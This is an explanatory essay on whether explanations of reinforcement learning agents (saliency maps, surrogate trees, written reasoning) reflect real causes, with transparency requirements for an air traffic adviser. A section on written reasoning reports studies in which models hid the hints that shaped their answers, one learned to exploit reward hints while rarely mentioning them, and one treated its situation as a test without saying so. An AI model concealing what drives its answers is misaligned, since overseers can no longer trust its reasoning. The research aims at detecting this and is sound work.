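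Such a study would need more people than most of those above. Individual scores in the Pac-Man prediction task varied by about 12 percentage points. At that level of variation, a comparison of two separate groups needs about 90 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. MAHALO had about 36 controllers in total. Having every controller use all three displays reduces the number needed to compare displays, but comparing training methods still requires separate groups, because controllers who have learned the policy by one method cannot start fresh with another. The study would have to recruit from several control centres, or start with trainees and check the main findings on a smaller number of experienced controllers.

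## Whether a readable explanation reports the real cause of an action

An operator can find an explanation clear, use it to predict the agent correctly, and still be wrong about why the agent acts as it does. Tests of operators cannot reveal this kind of error, because it concerns how the agent works.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the action. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for methods that score how much each part of an input matters. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the model responds to changes in the input. The changes must also be of a kind that occurred in training, because the model's response to a bizarre input reveals little about its ordinary behaviour. Whether clear explanations can make an opaque agent transparent depends on how faithful they are.

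### Computing a saliency map from Q-values

Many saliency maps for agents come from one procedure, which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) set out in *Explain Your Move*. Change one feature of the situation, ask the network for its Q-values again, and score the feature by how far they moved. Then repeat this for every feature and colour the picture by score. The features are pixels or objects in an Atari game and the 64 squares in chess. For their *Ms. Pac-Man* maps, Iyer and colleagues used a simple score:

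S = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

Here a is the action the agent chose, s is the situation, and s′ is the same situation with one feature changed.

Puri and colleagues object that this score ignores the other actions. Removing the white queen from a chessboard can lower the value of every move, so the queen gets a high score even if it has nothing to do with the move played. Their own method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

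P(s, a) = e^Q(s, a) ÷ (sum of e^Q(s, b) over all actions b)

It then measures Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share when the feature changes. A second quantity, K, is 1 if the other actions' shares stay in the same proportion to each other, and falls toward 0 as those proportions change more. The final score, 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp), is high only if both K and Δp are high.

Suppose a deep Q-network with exact values controls the corridor robot. At the start, left is worth 5.31 and right −16.2, so the robot goes left. K is always 1 here because the robot has only one other action.

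| Change to the input | New value of left | New value of right | Iyer and colleagues' score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery from 2 to 8 | 6.56 | 8.10 | −1.25 | 0.90 |
| Battery from 2 to 0 | −20 | −20 | 25.31 | 0.67 |
| Distance from 3 to 1 | −16.2 | 10 | 21.51 | 1.00 |

With 8 units the robot would go right, so the battery reading decides the move. But the simple score is slightly negative, because a fuller battery also makes going left more valuable. SARFA avoids this error, but both scores depend on which value replaces the real reading. There is no neutral value that means "no battery reading", and painting over a ball on a screen raises the same problem.

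*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for agents that have no Q-values. The method blurs a small patch of the screen and maps how much the policy network's output scores change across all actions. A second map shows how much the agent's estimate of future reward changes.

### Testing the stories people read into the maps

In the game *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it and breaks many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues saw the tunnel's location light up on the map of expected reward and stay lit until the tunnel was finished. A viewer could easily conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

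Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this conclusion in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They used a version of the game that let them set the position of every object, and moved the bricks and tunnel sideways together. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel at about the same strength. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

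Atrey and colleagues' second test used *Amidar*, a maze game in which the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. They reset the display at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, so the display did affect its play. Yet the highlight on the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in normal games. The maps could show viewers that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or which changes would ruin its play.

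In the same game, enemies near the player seemed to light up more than distant ones, but the researchers found no consistent relation between distance and brightness across the five enemies. Over 1,000 frames, one enemy showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), which shrank to −0.03 when the researchers moved that enemy themselves.

Researchers had rarely run experiments to check explanations based on saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

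These experiments are stronger evidence against people's interpretations than against the maps. An agent could have learned to exploit tunnels only on one side of the screen, and a map that changed when the tunnel moved would then be accurate. The mistake would be inferring from a bright patch that the agent aims at tunnels in general. Such a mistake is still a problem for transparency in Vouros's sense, which depends on what users take from the explanation. The experiments covered two games and one training method, so they do not show how often such interpretations fail.

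### Whether the maps depend on the right parts of the network

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four games and also found faults in the maps themselves. The researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, which should change a faithful map a great deal. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the action. Huber and colleagues traced this to the method's formula, which adds up changes across all actions. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem.

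In their second test, the researchers covered the whole screen and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the network's Q-value for its original action should recover quickly. The results depended heavily on what covered the screen. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, when the cover was black, maps made by blacking out patches scored 3.08 and random maps scored 0.53. When the cover was random noise, the same maps scored 0.54 and the random maps 0.85. No method did well in every version of the test. The best methods also depended on whether the researchers wanted to know why the agent valued the situation or why it preferred one action to the others.

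In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to answer Atrey and colleagues' criticism. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over a fixed set of screens, and compare agents trained under different conditions. They then repeat the analysis with other saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour. They accept that saliency alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature. Saliency maps are therefore a good source of hypotheses for a developer who has time to test them, but an operator who sees one map during a shift has no chance to do so.

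A supplier who adds saliency maps to an opaque agent and calls the system transparent is therefore relying on weak evidence, though Mohseni and colleagues' definition might allow the label. The results do not affect transparency in the sense of a readable policy, because a person who can read the rule the agent runs does not need a saliency map.

### What a fidelity score means over a whole trajectory

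A surrogate looks more promising than a map because it gives a rule. Researchers usually judge it by its fidelity, the share of test situations in which it picks the same action as the agent. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) report 97.9% fidelity for decision trees that imitate simulated drones.

High fidelity on single steps can mean low fidelity on sequences. If a surrogate matches the agent on 95% of steps, and errors are independent, the chance that it matches a whole 20-step trajectory is

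0.95²⁰ = 0.36

An agent's surrogate has to be right at every step to reproduce a trip, whereas a classifier's surrogate has only one prediction to get right for each loan application. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 steps of a trip right is 0.82 at 99% accuracy per step and 0.65 at Farooq and Iqbal's 97.9%.

Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. A surrogate with 95% fidelity makes one error per 20-step trajectory on average. If every trajectory contains exactly one error, the surrogate never matches a whole trajectory. If all the errors fall in 5% of the trajectories, where it gets every step wrong, it fully matches the other 95%.

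In the corridor, the fitted rule agrees with the network in 53 of 55 combinations, or 96.4%. If agreement at each step were independent, the rule would have a 77% chance of matching the network throughout a seven-step trip. But a trip that starts with 2 units and the parcel 3 steps away never reaches either combination where they disagree, so the rule always matches it. A trip that starts with 3 units and the parcel 4 steps away begins at one of those two combinations, where the rule sends the robot to the charger but the network's choice leaves it stranded.

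A surrogate's errors can also lead to further errors once it controls the agent and meets unfamiliar situations. VIPER's repeated rounds of training are meant to reduce this problem. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree fitted to a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree's forces closely matched the network's on a fixed set of recorded states. But when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, whereas the network pushed smoothly.

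### The right action for the wrong reason

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may give the wrong reason. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks on the same expert decisions from different random starting weights. They then used software to compute every state each policy can reach and its probability. Some of the networks behaved identically but differed in how important each input feature was. For example, one might rely most on fuel and another on position.

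Gross and colleagues used saliency rankings to compare the networks, so flaws in saliency maps could explain part of the difference. But they also found that a combination of such networks could cope better with a changed environment than a single network, which suggests that the networks differ in ways that matter outside the original task.

In *Pong*, a clearer case, Delfosse and colleagues' agents followed the opponent's paddle, whose height almost always matched the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may even have been the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen. A surrogate that received only the ball's position could probably have copied most of these agents' moves in ordinary games. Its rule, "move towards the ball", would be easy to understand but would give the wrong reason for the agents' moves.

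Some saliency methods can also highlight features that play no causal role. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) proposes learning a mask that hides parts of the input while keeping the policy's output as close as possible to the original. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that matching the agent's actions in this way can pick out such non-causal features, and proposes looking for the features that affect the agent's reward instead.

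An explanation can also show that an action was good without showing why the agent took it. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) explains a path by forcing the agent to take a different action at each step and comparing the outcomes. In one task, every forced detour from the selected path took longer. For the corridor robot, this method would show that going right at the start leads to failure. That would justify the left turn without describing how the network produced it, a distinction Krishnan also draws.

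A surrogate with perfect fidelity to the network is therefore not enough for Filan, who wants the algorithm itself, or for Rosenfeld and Richardson, who want the interpretation to follow the algorithm's logic. It also does not meet Vouros's requirement that an explanation identify the elements that affect the agent's response. Rudin can avoid the problem by replacing the network with the surrogate, whose rule then becomes the real cause of the action.

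### Written reasoning

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Training often rewards the final answer, but that reward doesn't require the text to explain fully how the model reached it. Unlike a saliency map, the text can be a real cause of the answer, because the model reads what it has written as it continues.

The text can still be unfaithful in two ways. It may have no effect on the answer, if the model had already computed the answer before writing the text, or it may affect the answer but omit another factor that also affected it.

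In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning omits influences on their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

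Further reinforcement learning on harder problems, with rewards for correct answers, at first made the model more likely to mention the hints it used. The rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a more difficult set. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

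The test is persuasive because the researchers know what changed the answer. However, it covers a narrow range of causes, and a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out much reasoning. The written reasoning may be more complete on problems that the model cannot solve without it. The models tested also date from early 2025, although the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier also found cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so.

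*Why2Speak* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its decision to intervene or hold back. It compares the model's decisions after the complete reasoning, after a shortened version, and after neutral filler. If filler leads to the same decisions as the real reasoning, the content of the reasoning probably doesn't affect them. The paper also compares the kind of intervention the model gives as its reason with the kind that small classifiers read from its internal activity.

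They then reward this dependence during training:

r = (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The term dep indicates whether finishing the reasoning leads to a different decision than cutting it short. If dep is 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they match, a correct decision earns 1.3 or 1, respectively, and a wrong one earns nothing.

This reward encourages reasoning that affects the decision, but it does not penalise omissions. A model could still earn the bonus while relying on both its text and an unmentioned hint, or by delaying its decision until the last sentence. Rewarding a measure makes it weaker evidence of faithfulness, so it matters that *Why2Speak* keeps the readings of internal activity out of the reward and uses them only for evaluation.

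*Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) applies a related test to an agent that cites part of an image as evidence. In the 77 cases where the agent had adopted such evidence, hiding that part of the image significantly worsened its performance. The agent therefore needed the evidence it cited, although it may also have used evidence it did not cite.

A developer who publishes a model's full reasoning provides transparency in the sense of disclosure, since readers can see exactly what the model wrote. But an auditor cannot conclude that a factor played no part just because the text doesn't mention it. The same problem arises for transparency in Vouros's sense if an operator relies on the text to explain a decision.

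### Predicting the agent without knowing the cause

Defenders of imperfect explanations can reply that people mostly need to know what an agent will do. Farooq and Iqbal's drone results support this reply. Flights lasted up to 200 steps, and if errors were independent, a tree with 97.9% fidelity would match its drone throughout a full-length flight only about 1% of the time. Yet the safety figures that software calculated from the trees were within 0.6 percentage points of those for the original networks in simulation. With seven drones, the calculated collision risk was 0.41%, and drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.38% of simulated flights. A tree can therefore predict average outcomes accurately even if it mispredicts many individual moves. However, the trees were more useful for calculation than for reading, because they had between about 1,800 and 4,200 internal nodes.

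*DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of an agent and its surroundings to look for situations in which the agent is likely to fail. After 30 steps, the model's predicted trajectories were closer to the real ones than a prediction that nothing would change, but in two of three comparisons they were only slightly closer than the average training trajectory. According to the paper, this is accurate enough to rank the riskiest situations first, and a proper simulator then checks each one.

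Both examples concern familiar conditions, where a false reason can predict as well as the true one. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed 15 Atari games in ways that mostly made them easier. In a road-crossing game, for example, they stopped all the cars. People improved on 13 of the games, but IMPALA, the agent that coped best among those trained directly on pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10. The data used to fit a surrogate to ordinary play would include no examples from the changed games, so the accuracy of its predictions there would depend on whether it had captured the agent's real reasons.

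The reply therefore works for a warehouse whose corridor never changes and whose engineers have tested the surrogate over whole trips. It is weaker for an agent that will meet untested conditions, the case that most concerns Filan.

### Planting the cause in advance

The best way to test whether an explanation reports the real cause of an action is to apply the explanation method to agents whose reasons researchers already know. In a simple version of this test, Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the top of the game screen that revealed an expert's preferred move, and trained agents to predict the expert's choice. Saliency maps helped non-experts recognise agents that relied on the hint. The hint had its own area of the screen, so a bright patch there was easy to interpret. A harder test would use two visible causes that normally move together.

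Researchers could use *Pong* to test whether an explanation reports the real cause of an agent's actions. They could train 20 agents against the normal opponent, whose paddle follows the ball, and 20 against an opponent that often stops after returning the ball, so that its paddle is a poor guide to the ball's position. They would confirm which object each agent follows by stopping the opponent and moving the ball and paddle separately, and would keep only agents that play alike in normal games. People who do not know the training history would then receive one kind of explanation for each agent and say whether the agent follows the ball or the paddle. Someone guessing would get 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4% of the time. A comparison group would see recordings of normal play without explanations.

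If people could identify the cause from maps or surrogates, clear explanations could make at least some opaque agents transparent in Vouros's sense. If they succeeded only with a readable policy that controls the agent, Rudin's case for replacing opaque models would be stronger. Methods that change a network's internal activity, as in the Sokoban study, might succeed where maps fail, which would support Filan's approach. For language models, the hint experiments already use this design, and researchers could repeat them with each new model. A method that fails to find a planted cause is unlikely to be reliable on an unknown one, but a method that passes may still miss causes that nobody thought to plant.

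## What a transparency framework for reinforcement learning agents must provide

A test with planted causes can show that an explanation method finds the real reason for an action, but it can't show that the right person will receive the explanation in time to use it. Researchers again disagree about what a supplier should deliver. Rudin would have it deliver a readable policy, Gilbert and colleagues a report, Filan the network's algorithm, and Vouros a message that an operator can use.

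Engineers have no ready specification for transparency. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in real systems, and the last is giving operators policies they can understand. They define the other eight formally and supply test environments for them, but do neither for this one. The arguments and experiments so far suggest nine requirements for such a specification. Each needs a test that a supplier could fail, because otherwise a buyer could not enforce it.

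### From a question to an accurate answer

A framework must first specify its audience and the question that audience asks. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, define a behaviour as transparent to an observer to the degree that the observer can see the relevant information about it. Calling an agent transparent therefore means little without specifying the observer.

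*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* shows how much the questions can differ between audiences. It is a case study from Project Bluebird, in which the Alan Turing Institute, the British air traffic provider NATS and the University of Exeter train agents in a simulation of the airspace around London. It describes a hypothetical trial in which one of these agents advises a controller on live traffic. The controller wants to know why the agent recommends this turn for this aircraft now. A developer wants to know which part of the reward dominated and where the policy was uncertain. A regulator wants evidence tied to the standards that human controllers have to meet. To test this requirement, designers could write down each question with the correct answers for 20 recorded situations, then check whether people from the relevant audience can answer it using the information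 they receive. If the designers cannot agree on the correct answers, the question is too vague.

The internals an explainer needs depend on the question being asked. Anyone who can run the policy in a simulator can find out what it will do next. To find out whether it would still turn if another aircraft were higher, they need permission to change the inputs, and to find out what it was trained to achieve, they need the reward. The Bluebird policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units, like the corridor network, and about 8,320 parameters. An outside engineer could test the access by using it to try to reproduce a sample of the supplier's explanations.

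A transparency framework must also provide a way to measure how accurate its explanations are. Checking how often a surrogate model matches the agent's actions at each step is not enough, because small error rates add up over a trajectory and the surrogate can match every action while relying on different factors. Suppose an agent recommends turning flight A and gives flight B as the reason. Engineers can move B away in the simulator and run the policy again. If the policy still recommends the turn, B was not the reason, unless another aircraft was also sufficient reason to turn. Engineers can also move an aircraft that the explanation left out. If the recommendation changes, the explanation omitted a cause. Repeating both checks over several hundred realistic situations gives one error rate for false reasons and another for missing ones. Engineers should report both rates separately for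 the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### Fitting the answer to the person

People need to be able to choose how much time and space an explanation covers. The planning system in the TAPAS trials explained delays flight by flight, but the operators manage whole sectors. A developer may need an even wider view. The Bluebird case study recommends studying how the parts of the reward balance across the whole policy, because the agent learned to maximise a long-run total, so a single part may not explain a single turn. One test is to request the same plan by flight, by sector and by hour. The totals should agree, and each user should be able to reach the level they need without help.

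The presentation also has to fit the time available. In the TAPAS conflict trials, Valle and colleagues first put the advice on a second screen and later moved it onto the radar screen. The experts involved found the move very useful, because controllers should not look away from the traffic. The advice should also use the standard phrases that controllers use with pilots, so that they don't have to translate it first. Researchers can test the presentation in simulated heavy traffic by counting how often controllers reach the right decision before the deadline. They should report the slowest 5% of decisions as well as the average, since the average can be ten seconds even when several decisions took forty.

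A short summary is safer if someone can trace it to the underlying facts. The TAPAS planners preferred totals, but they valued being able to trace a solution to the flights it affected. Valle and colleagues consider this traceability key to transparency. To test traceability, an auditor who did not build the system could pick summaries at random, trace each statement to the logged inputs and recalculate it.

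### After the agent goes into service

Investigators need records made at the time of the events they are investigating. In the Bluebird scenario, the trial team records every recommendation and the controller's response, and documents the reasons for the reward weights, the source of the training data and each version of the policy. An outsider can test these records by picking a recommendation from three months ago and trying to reproduce it. During training, PPO agents sample actions at random from the policy's probabilities. If an agent still does this in service, the log must include the result of each draw, or a rerun may produce a different action.

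When the policy changes, earlier measurements no longer show that the explanations are accurate. The Bluebird case study avoids this problem during the trial by freezing the policy. After retraining, engineers would have to repeat the accuracy tests. They should also run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and compare their moves, because operators who learned the old policy will expect the old moves. The cases where the moves differ make good questions for a new prediction test. A company can check its release process by submitting a version with one deliberate change and seeing whether the tests catch it.

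The last requirement is a warning when the agent leaves familiar conditions. The Bluebird agent trained on clean and complete data, but in live use it would depend on radar and flight plans that can arrive late or with gaps. Its advice could become unreliable without any obvious sign. The case study suggests watching for a sudden drop in the value estimate, but this shows only that the agent expects less reward, which could also happen in ordinary busy traffic. Another candidate is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how undecided it is:

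H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. With three actions at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, H is 0.57. At 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, it is 1.57, close to the maximum of 1.58. High entropy is a useful warning, but a network can also strongly favour one action in a situation unlike any in its training, so low entropy is only weak evidence that the choice is sound. Engineers therefore also need to check the inputs directly, including details such as the age of the last radar reading.

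They can test the warnings by replaying radar gaps, outdated flight plans and unusual traffic, and counting missed warnings and false alarms. Even a low false alarm rate matters, because the TAPAS system received new data every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour. If 1% of updates triggered a false alarm and real trouble came once in 100 hours, a controller would see about 120 false warnings for each real one, and most people would stop checking them.

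### What the practical limits cost

Time and attention limit the operator most. The Bluebird case study describes a conflict in how explanations affect attention. People who mostly monitor a reliable system gradually lose track of the situation, and explanations might keep them engaged. But the more text they have to read, the less attention they can give the traffic, even if the text is accurate.

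How much computation an explanation needs depends on its kind. Suppose a sector contains 20 aircraft with five features each. Changing the features one at a time means running the policy 100 times, which takes a network of 8,320 parameters a fraction of a second. Projecting what would happen after each change takes far more computation. A ten-minute projection in 30-second steps has 20 steps, so 100 projections need 2,000. In each step, the simulator has to move all 20 aircraft. Engineers could run the first calculation for every piece of advice and save the second for training and investigations. An explanation can also take longer than the agent's decision. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that recommender systems often have only milliseconds to respond, but a user who asks for a reason can usually wait longer.

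Confidentiality and security limit what each audience can see. UK data protection law may apply to the adviser's records, which contain flight data and the actions of individual controllers. More openness can also change behaviour for the worse. Woodgate and colleagues describe agents that, when they can see who belongs to their own group, cooperate within it and defect against everyone else. Something similar could happen with the TAPAS delay planner, whose users insisted that it not favour any airline. If airlines knew its exact rule, they could check that it was fair, but they could also file flight plans designed to push delays onto competitors. A compromise would be to publish total delays by airline and give the full rule only to an auditor, whom the airlines would have to trust.

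When several agents act at once, each agent's action depends partly on what the others do. Each flight in the TAPAS planner was an agent, so an explanation of one delay could in principle involve every other flight. Even 20 flights form 190 pairs. Woodgate and colleagues add that examining agents one at a time may not reveal how the whole system behaves. An explanation could start with the joint plan and then name only the flights whose removal would change it. This keeps the explanation short but requires extra simulations to identify those flights.

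A buyer may also lack access to the supplier's model. With only logs, the buyer can measure how well a simple rule predicts the agent, but cannot remove flight B and see what changes. The buyer can run that test if the supplier lets them try the agent on invented traffic, though this still doesn't reveal the reward or the network's algorithm. The buyer can ask for a statement of the reward and for notice of every new version. To check that the supplier gives notice, the buyer could run the same 500 situations every week. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, a different answer would show that the policy has changed, though a policy could also change without altering any of the 500 answers.

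### Existing frameworks

IEEE 7001, an international standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets graded levels of transparency for each group of stakeholders. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as treating transparency as measurable and testable. Because a system could score high for certifiers and low for users, a supplier can't use a thorough certification file to hide a poor display. The user grade covers what a system offers its users, so measuring what they understand would take a separate test, such as asking them to predict what the agent will do. The standard covers autonomous systems in general, so buyers of a learned agent should also ask about its reward and retraining.

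The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting more specific demands and published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposed rules are meant to match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

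The proposed rules do not cover the reinforcement learning used to develop an air traffic adviser, but EASA's draft technical guidance does. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened the latest version of its Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning and what the agency calls Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

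The guidance distinguishes explainability in development from explainability in operation, which fits the need to name an audience. The previous version, Issue 02 from EASA, also covers the conditions a system is designed for, which could serve as a basis for warnings about unfamiliar ones. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed rules adjust the demands to a system's authority and its effect on safety, so a system that only advises would presumably face lighter demands than one that acts alone. But Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that the agency does not specify which tools and processes developers should use, so how to meet its objectives remains an open question.

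Two proposals from 2026 focus on agents built from language models. Raza and colleagues want each decision to come with a "Minimal Explanation Packet". It contains a summary of the plan and rejected alternatives, references to the evidence, each tool's inputs and outputs, any safety rules that applied, and timestamped signatures. It also contains hashes, short fingerprints computed from the records. An auditor can later recompute a record's hash to check that nobody has altered the record. Before the system releases a decision, software checks the signatures and hashes and measures how well the plan agrees with the recorded steps. If a check fails, the software alerts a person and reverses the action.

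This would help with tracing and audit, but it suits a conflict adviser less well. A PPO policy may have no explicit plan to put in the packet, so engineers would have to fill that field with a projection from a simulator. Nobody can undo a turn that an aircraft has already made. Steps that match the plan also don't establish the cause, because a language model could state a plan, follow it exactly and still omit the hint that led it to choose that plan.

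*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets a minimum of four kinds of record, covering changes in the agent's state, its activities, its decisions and requests for help, and its interactions with people. The framework can also require human approval for high-risk or low-confidence actions. This comes close to a warning about unfamiliar conditions, provided the agent's confidence falls when conditions change.

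| Framework | Systems it covers | Requirements it serves best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Autonomous systems in general | A named audience | Assessors can grade a system, but user understanding needs a separate test |
| EASA's proposed rules | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Assurance and human factors | Draft |
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning | Audience, familiar conditions | Draft guidance |
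| TAPAS principles | Automated air traffic management | Detail, time, tracing | Drawn from simulator trials of two learned systems |
| Bluebird case study | A reinforcement learning adviser | Audience, records, data warnings | Hypothetical trial |
| Raza and colleagues | Language-model agents | Tracing, records | No empirical validation |
| Cheng and colleagues | AI agents in companies | Records, requests for help | An email agent as illustration, with no evaluation |

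The TAPAS principles have the closest connection to experiments with reinforcement learning. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the team extrapolated them from its two sets of trials so that others could apply them elsewhere. The trials are evidence about those two systems, but they don't establish whether designers who follow the principles produce better explanations for other systems.

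### A conflict adviser from certification to investigation

In this invented example, an adviser with a frozen policy network covers one sector of high-altitude airspace. Like the TAPAS system, it receives new data every 30 seconds and looks ten minutes ahead. Only the controller can give instructions to pilots. Flights A and B are at the same altitude and will pass 3 nautical miles apart in six minutes, although the minimum is 5. The adviser recommends turning A left by 10 degrees for four minutes and then sending it direct to a later point on its route, which should increase the distance to 7 nautical miles.

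For certification, the developer shows the regulator how the reward weights safe separation against staying on route and avoiding needless instructions, and how the agent behaves with other weights. The file includes the error rates for false and missing reasons, the traffic and data conditions of the tests, and the conditions in which the adviser must not give advice. It should also show that the advice obeys basic rules. For example, TAPAS controllers asked for solutions that respect each aircraft's performance, such as its maximum altitude.

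Human assessors could also examine the adviser. Bluebird's Machine Basic Training adapts the NATS course for trainee controllers, and certified assessors have used it to grade rule-based and optimisation-based agents. Human trainees must explain their decisions as well as make them. According to the Bluebird case study, it is still an open question what would count as an explanation from a reinforcement learning agent.

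In training, controllers see much more than they will see on duty. They can inspect the reasons for a recommendation, the options the adviser ranked lower, and a readable account of the policy with its known exceptions. They predict the adviser's next recommendation in recorded traffic, then compare their prediction with what it recommended. They also practise taking over when the adviser fails, with and without a warning. Valle and colleagues observed that trust takes a long time to build and that one bad failure can destroy it quickly. Controllers should therefore meet the adviser's typical failures in a simulator before they meet them on duty.

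During a shift, the radar screen shows one line beside flight A: "Left 10°, direct in 4 min. Closest 7 miles, now 3." The controller can open the reason for the advice or look for other solutions. The line includes when the aircraft should return to its route because TAPAS controllers wanted to know this. A separate monitor, like the one in TAPAS, checks that the aircraft turns. If the radar data is too old, the line reads "No advice, radar data late" and the controller works without the adviser.

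All the figures in the following time budget are invented for illustration. The budget assumes that the controller should deal with the advice before the next update.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Receive and check the data | 1 |
| Run the policy and project the effect | 2 |
| Notice and read the advice | 5 |
| Compare it with the traffic on the radar | 8 |
| Speak to the pilot and hear the instruction repeated | 10 |
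| Margin | 4 |
| Total | 30 |

At 240 words a minute, a twelve-word reason takes 3 seconds to read, which uses most of the margin. If a second conflict appears in the same update, the controller's part doubles from 23 to 46 seconds. Adding 3 seconds for the computer brings the total to 49, so the controller is late even before reading any reasons. Faster computing would save at most 3 seconds. The adviser would help more by warning earlier or marking the conflict that can wait.

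Now suppose that the controller accepts the advice, but A and B pass only 4 miles apart. The investigators have the inputs as the adviser received them, the policy version, the probability of each action, the text on the screen and the times of the radio calls. They replay the inputs and get the same advice, so the policy ran as it should have. The radar record shows that A turned on time. But the logged inputs show that the adviser was using an old flight plan for B, which had since changed speed. When the investigators enter the correct speed, the adviser recommends a turn of 20 degrees. The immediate fault was therefore in the data, and even a perfect explanation of the policy would not have revealed it. The investigators must next find out why the data check did not catch the error.

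### When an accurate reason takes too long

Meeting the requirement for accuracy can make it harder to meet the requirement for speed. Suppose the adviser recommends that A turn left because B is ahead and a third aircraft, C, is on the right. "Conflict with B" is true and quick to read, but it doesn't explain why A should go left. A controller who prefers right turns might reverse the advice and, in heavy traffic, might not notice on the radar that this sends A towards C. Adding "C on the right" makes the reason more complete, but details like this take the controller another second or two to read for every conflict in the sector.

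Rudin would look for a readable policy that controllers could learn before their shift. They would then know that the adviser turns aircraft away from other traffic, so the message would need only a few words. This depends on finding such a policy that performs well in a crowded sector.

Those who understand transparency as disclosure could keep the short message and store the full reason in the log. They would also publish how often the messages leave out a cause. This would help an investigator but not a controller about to turn A right.

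Filan would want developers to find out before deployment whether the network always takes a third aircraft into account, and how. That could prevent bad advice, but not this mistake, because here the advice is good and the controller changes it.

Under Vouros's requirements, an explanation would have to mention C whenever leaving it out could lead the controller to a worse decision. The display could also highlight C on the radar, which the controller may understand faster than words. Researchers could test the highlight by giving controllers the same traffic with and without it and counting how many turn A towards C.

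Vouros's answer deals with the mistake most directly, and it works better if controllers have already studied the policy in training. When even the shortest accurate reason will not fit, the adviser should show only its recommendation and the expected effect. Controllers then have to rely on their own view of the traffic, but a misleading reason could draw their attention away from the aircraft that matters.
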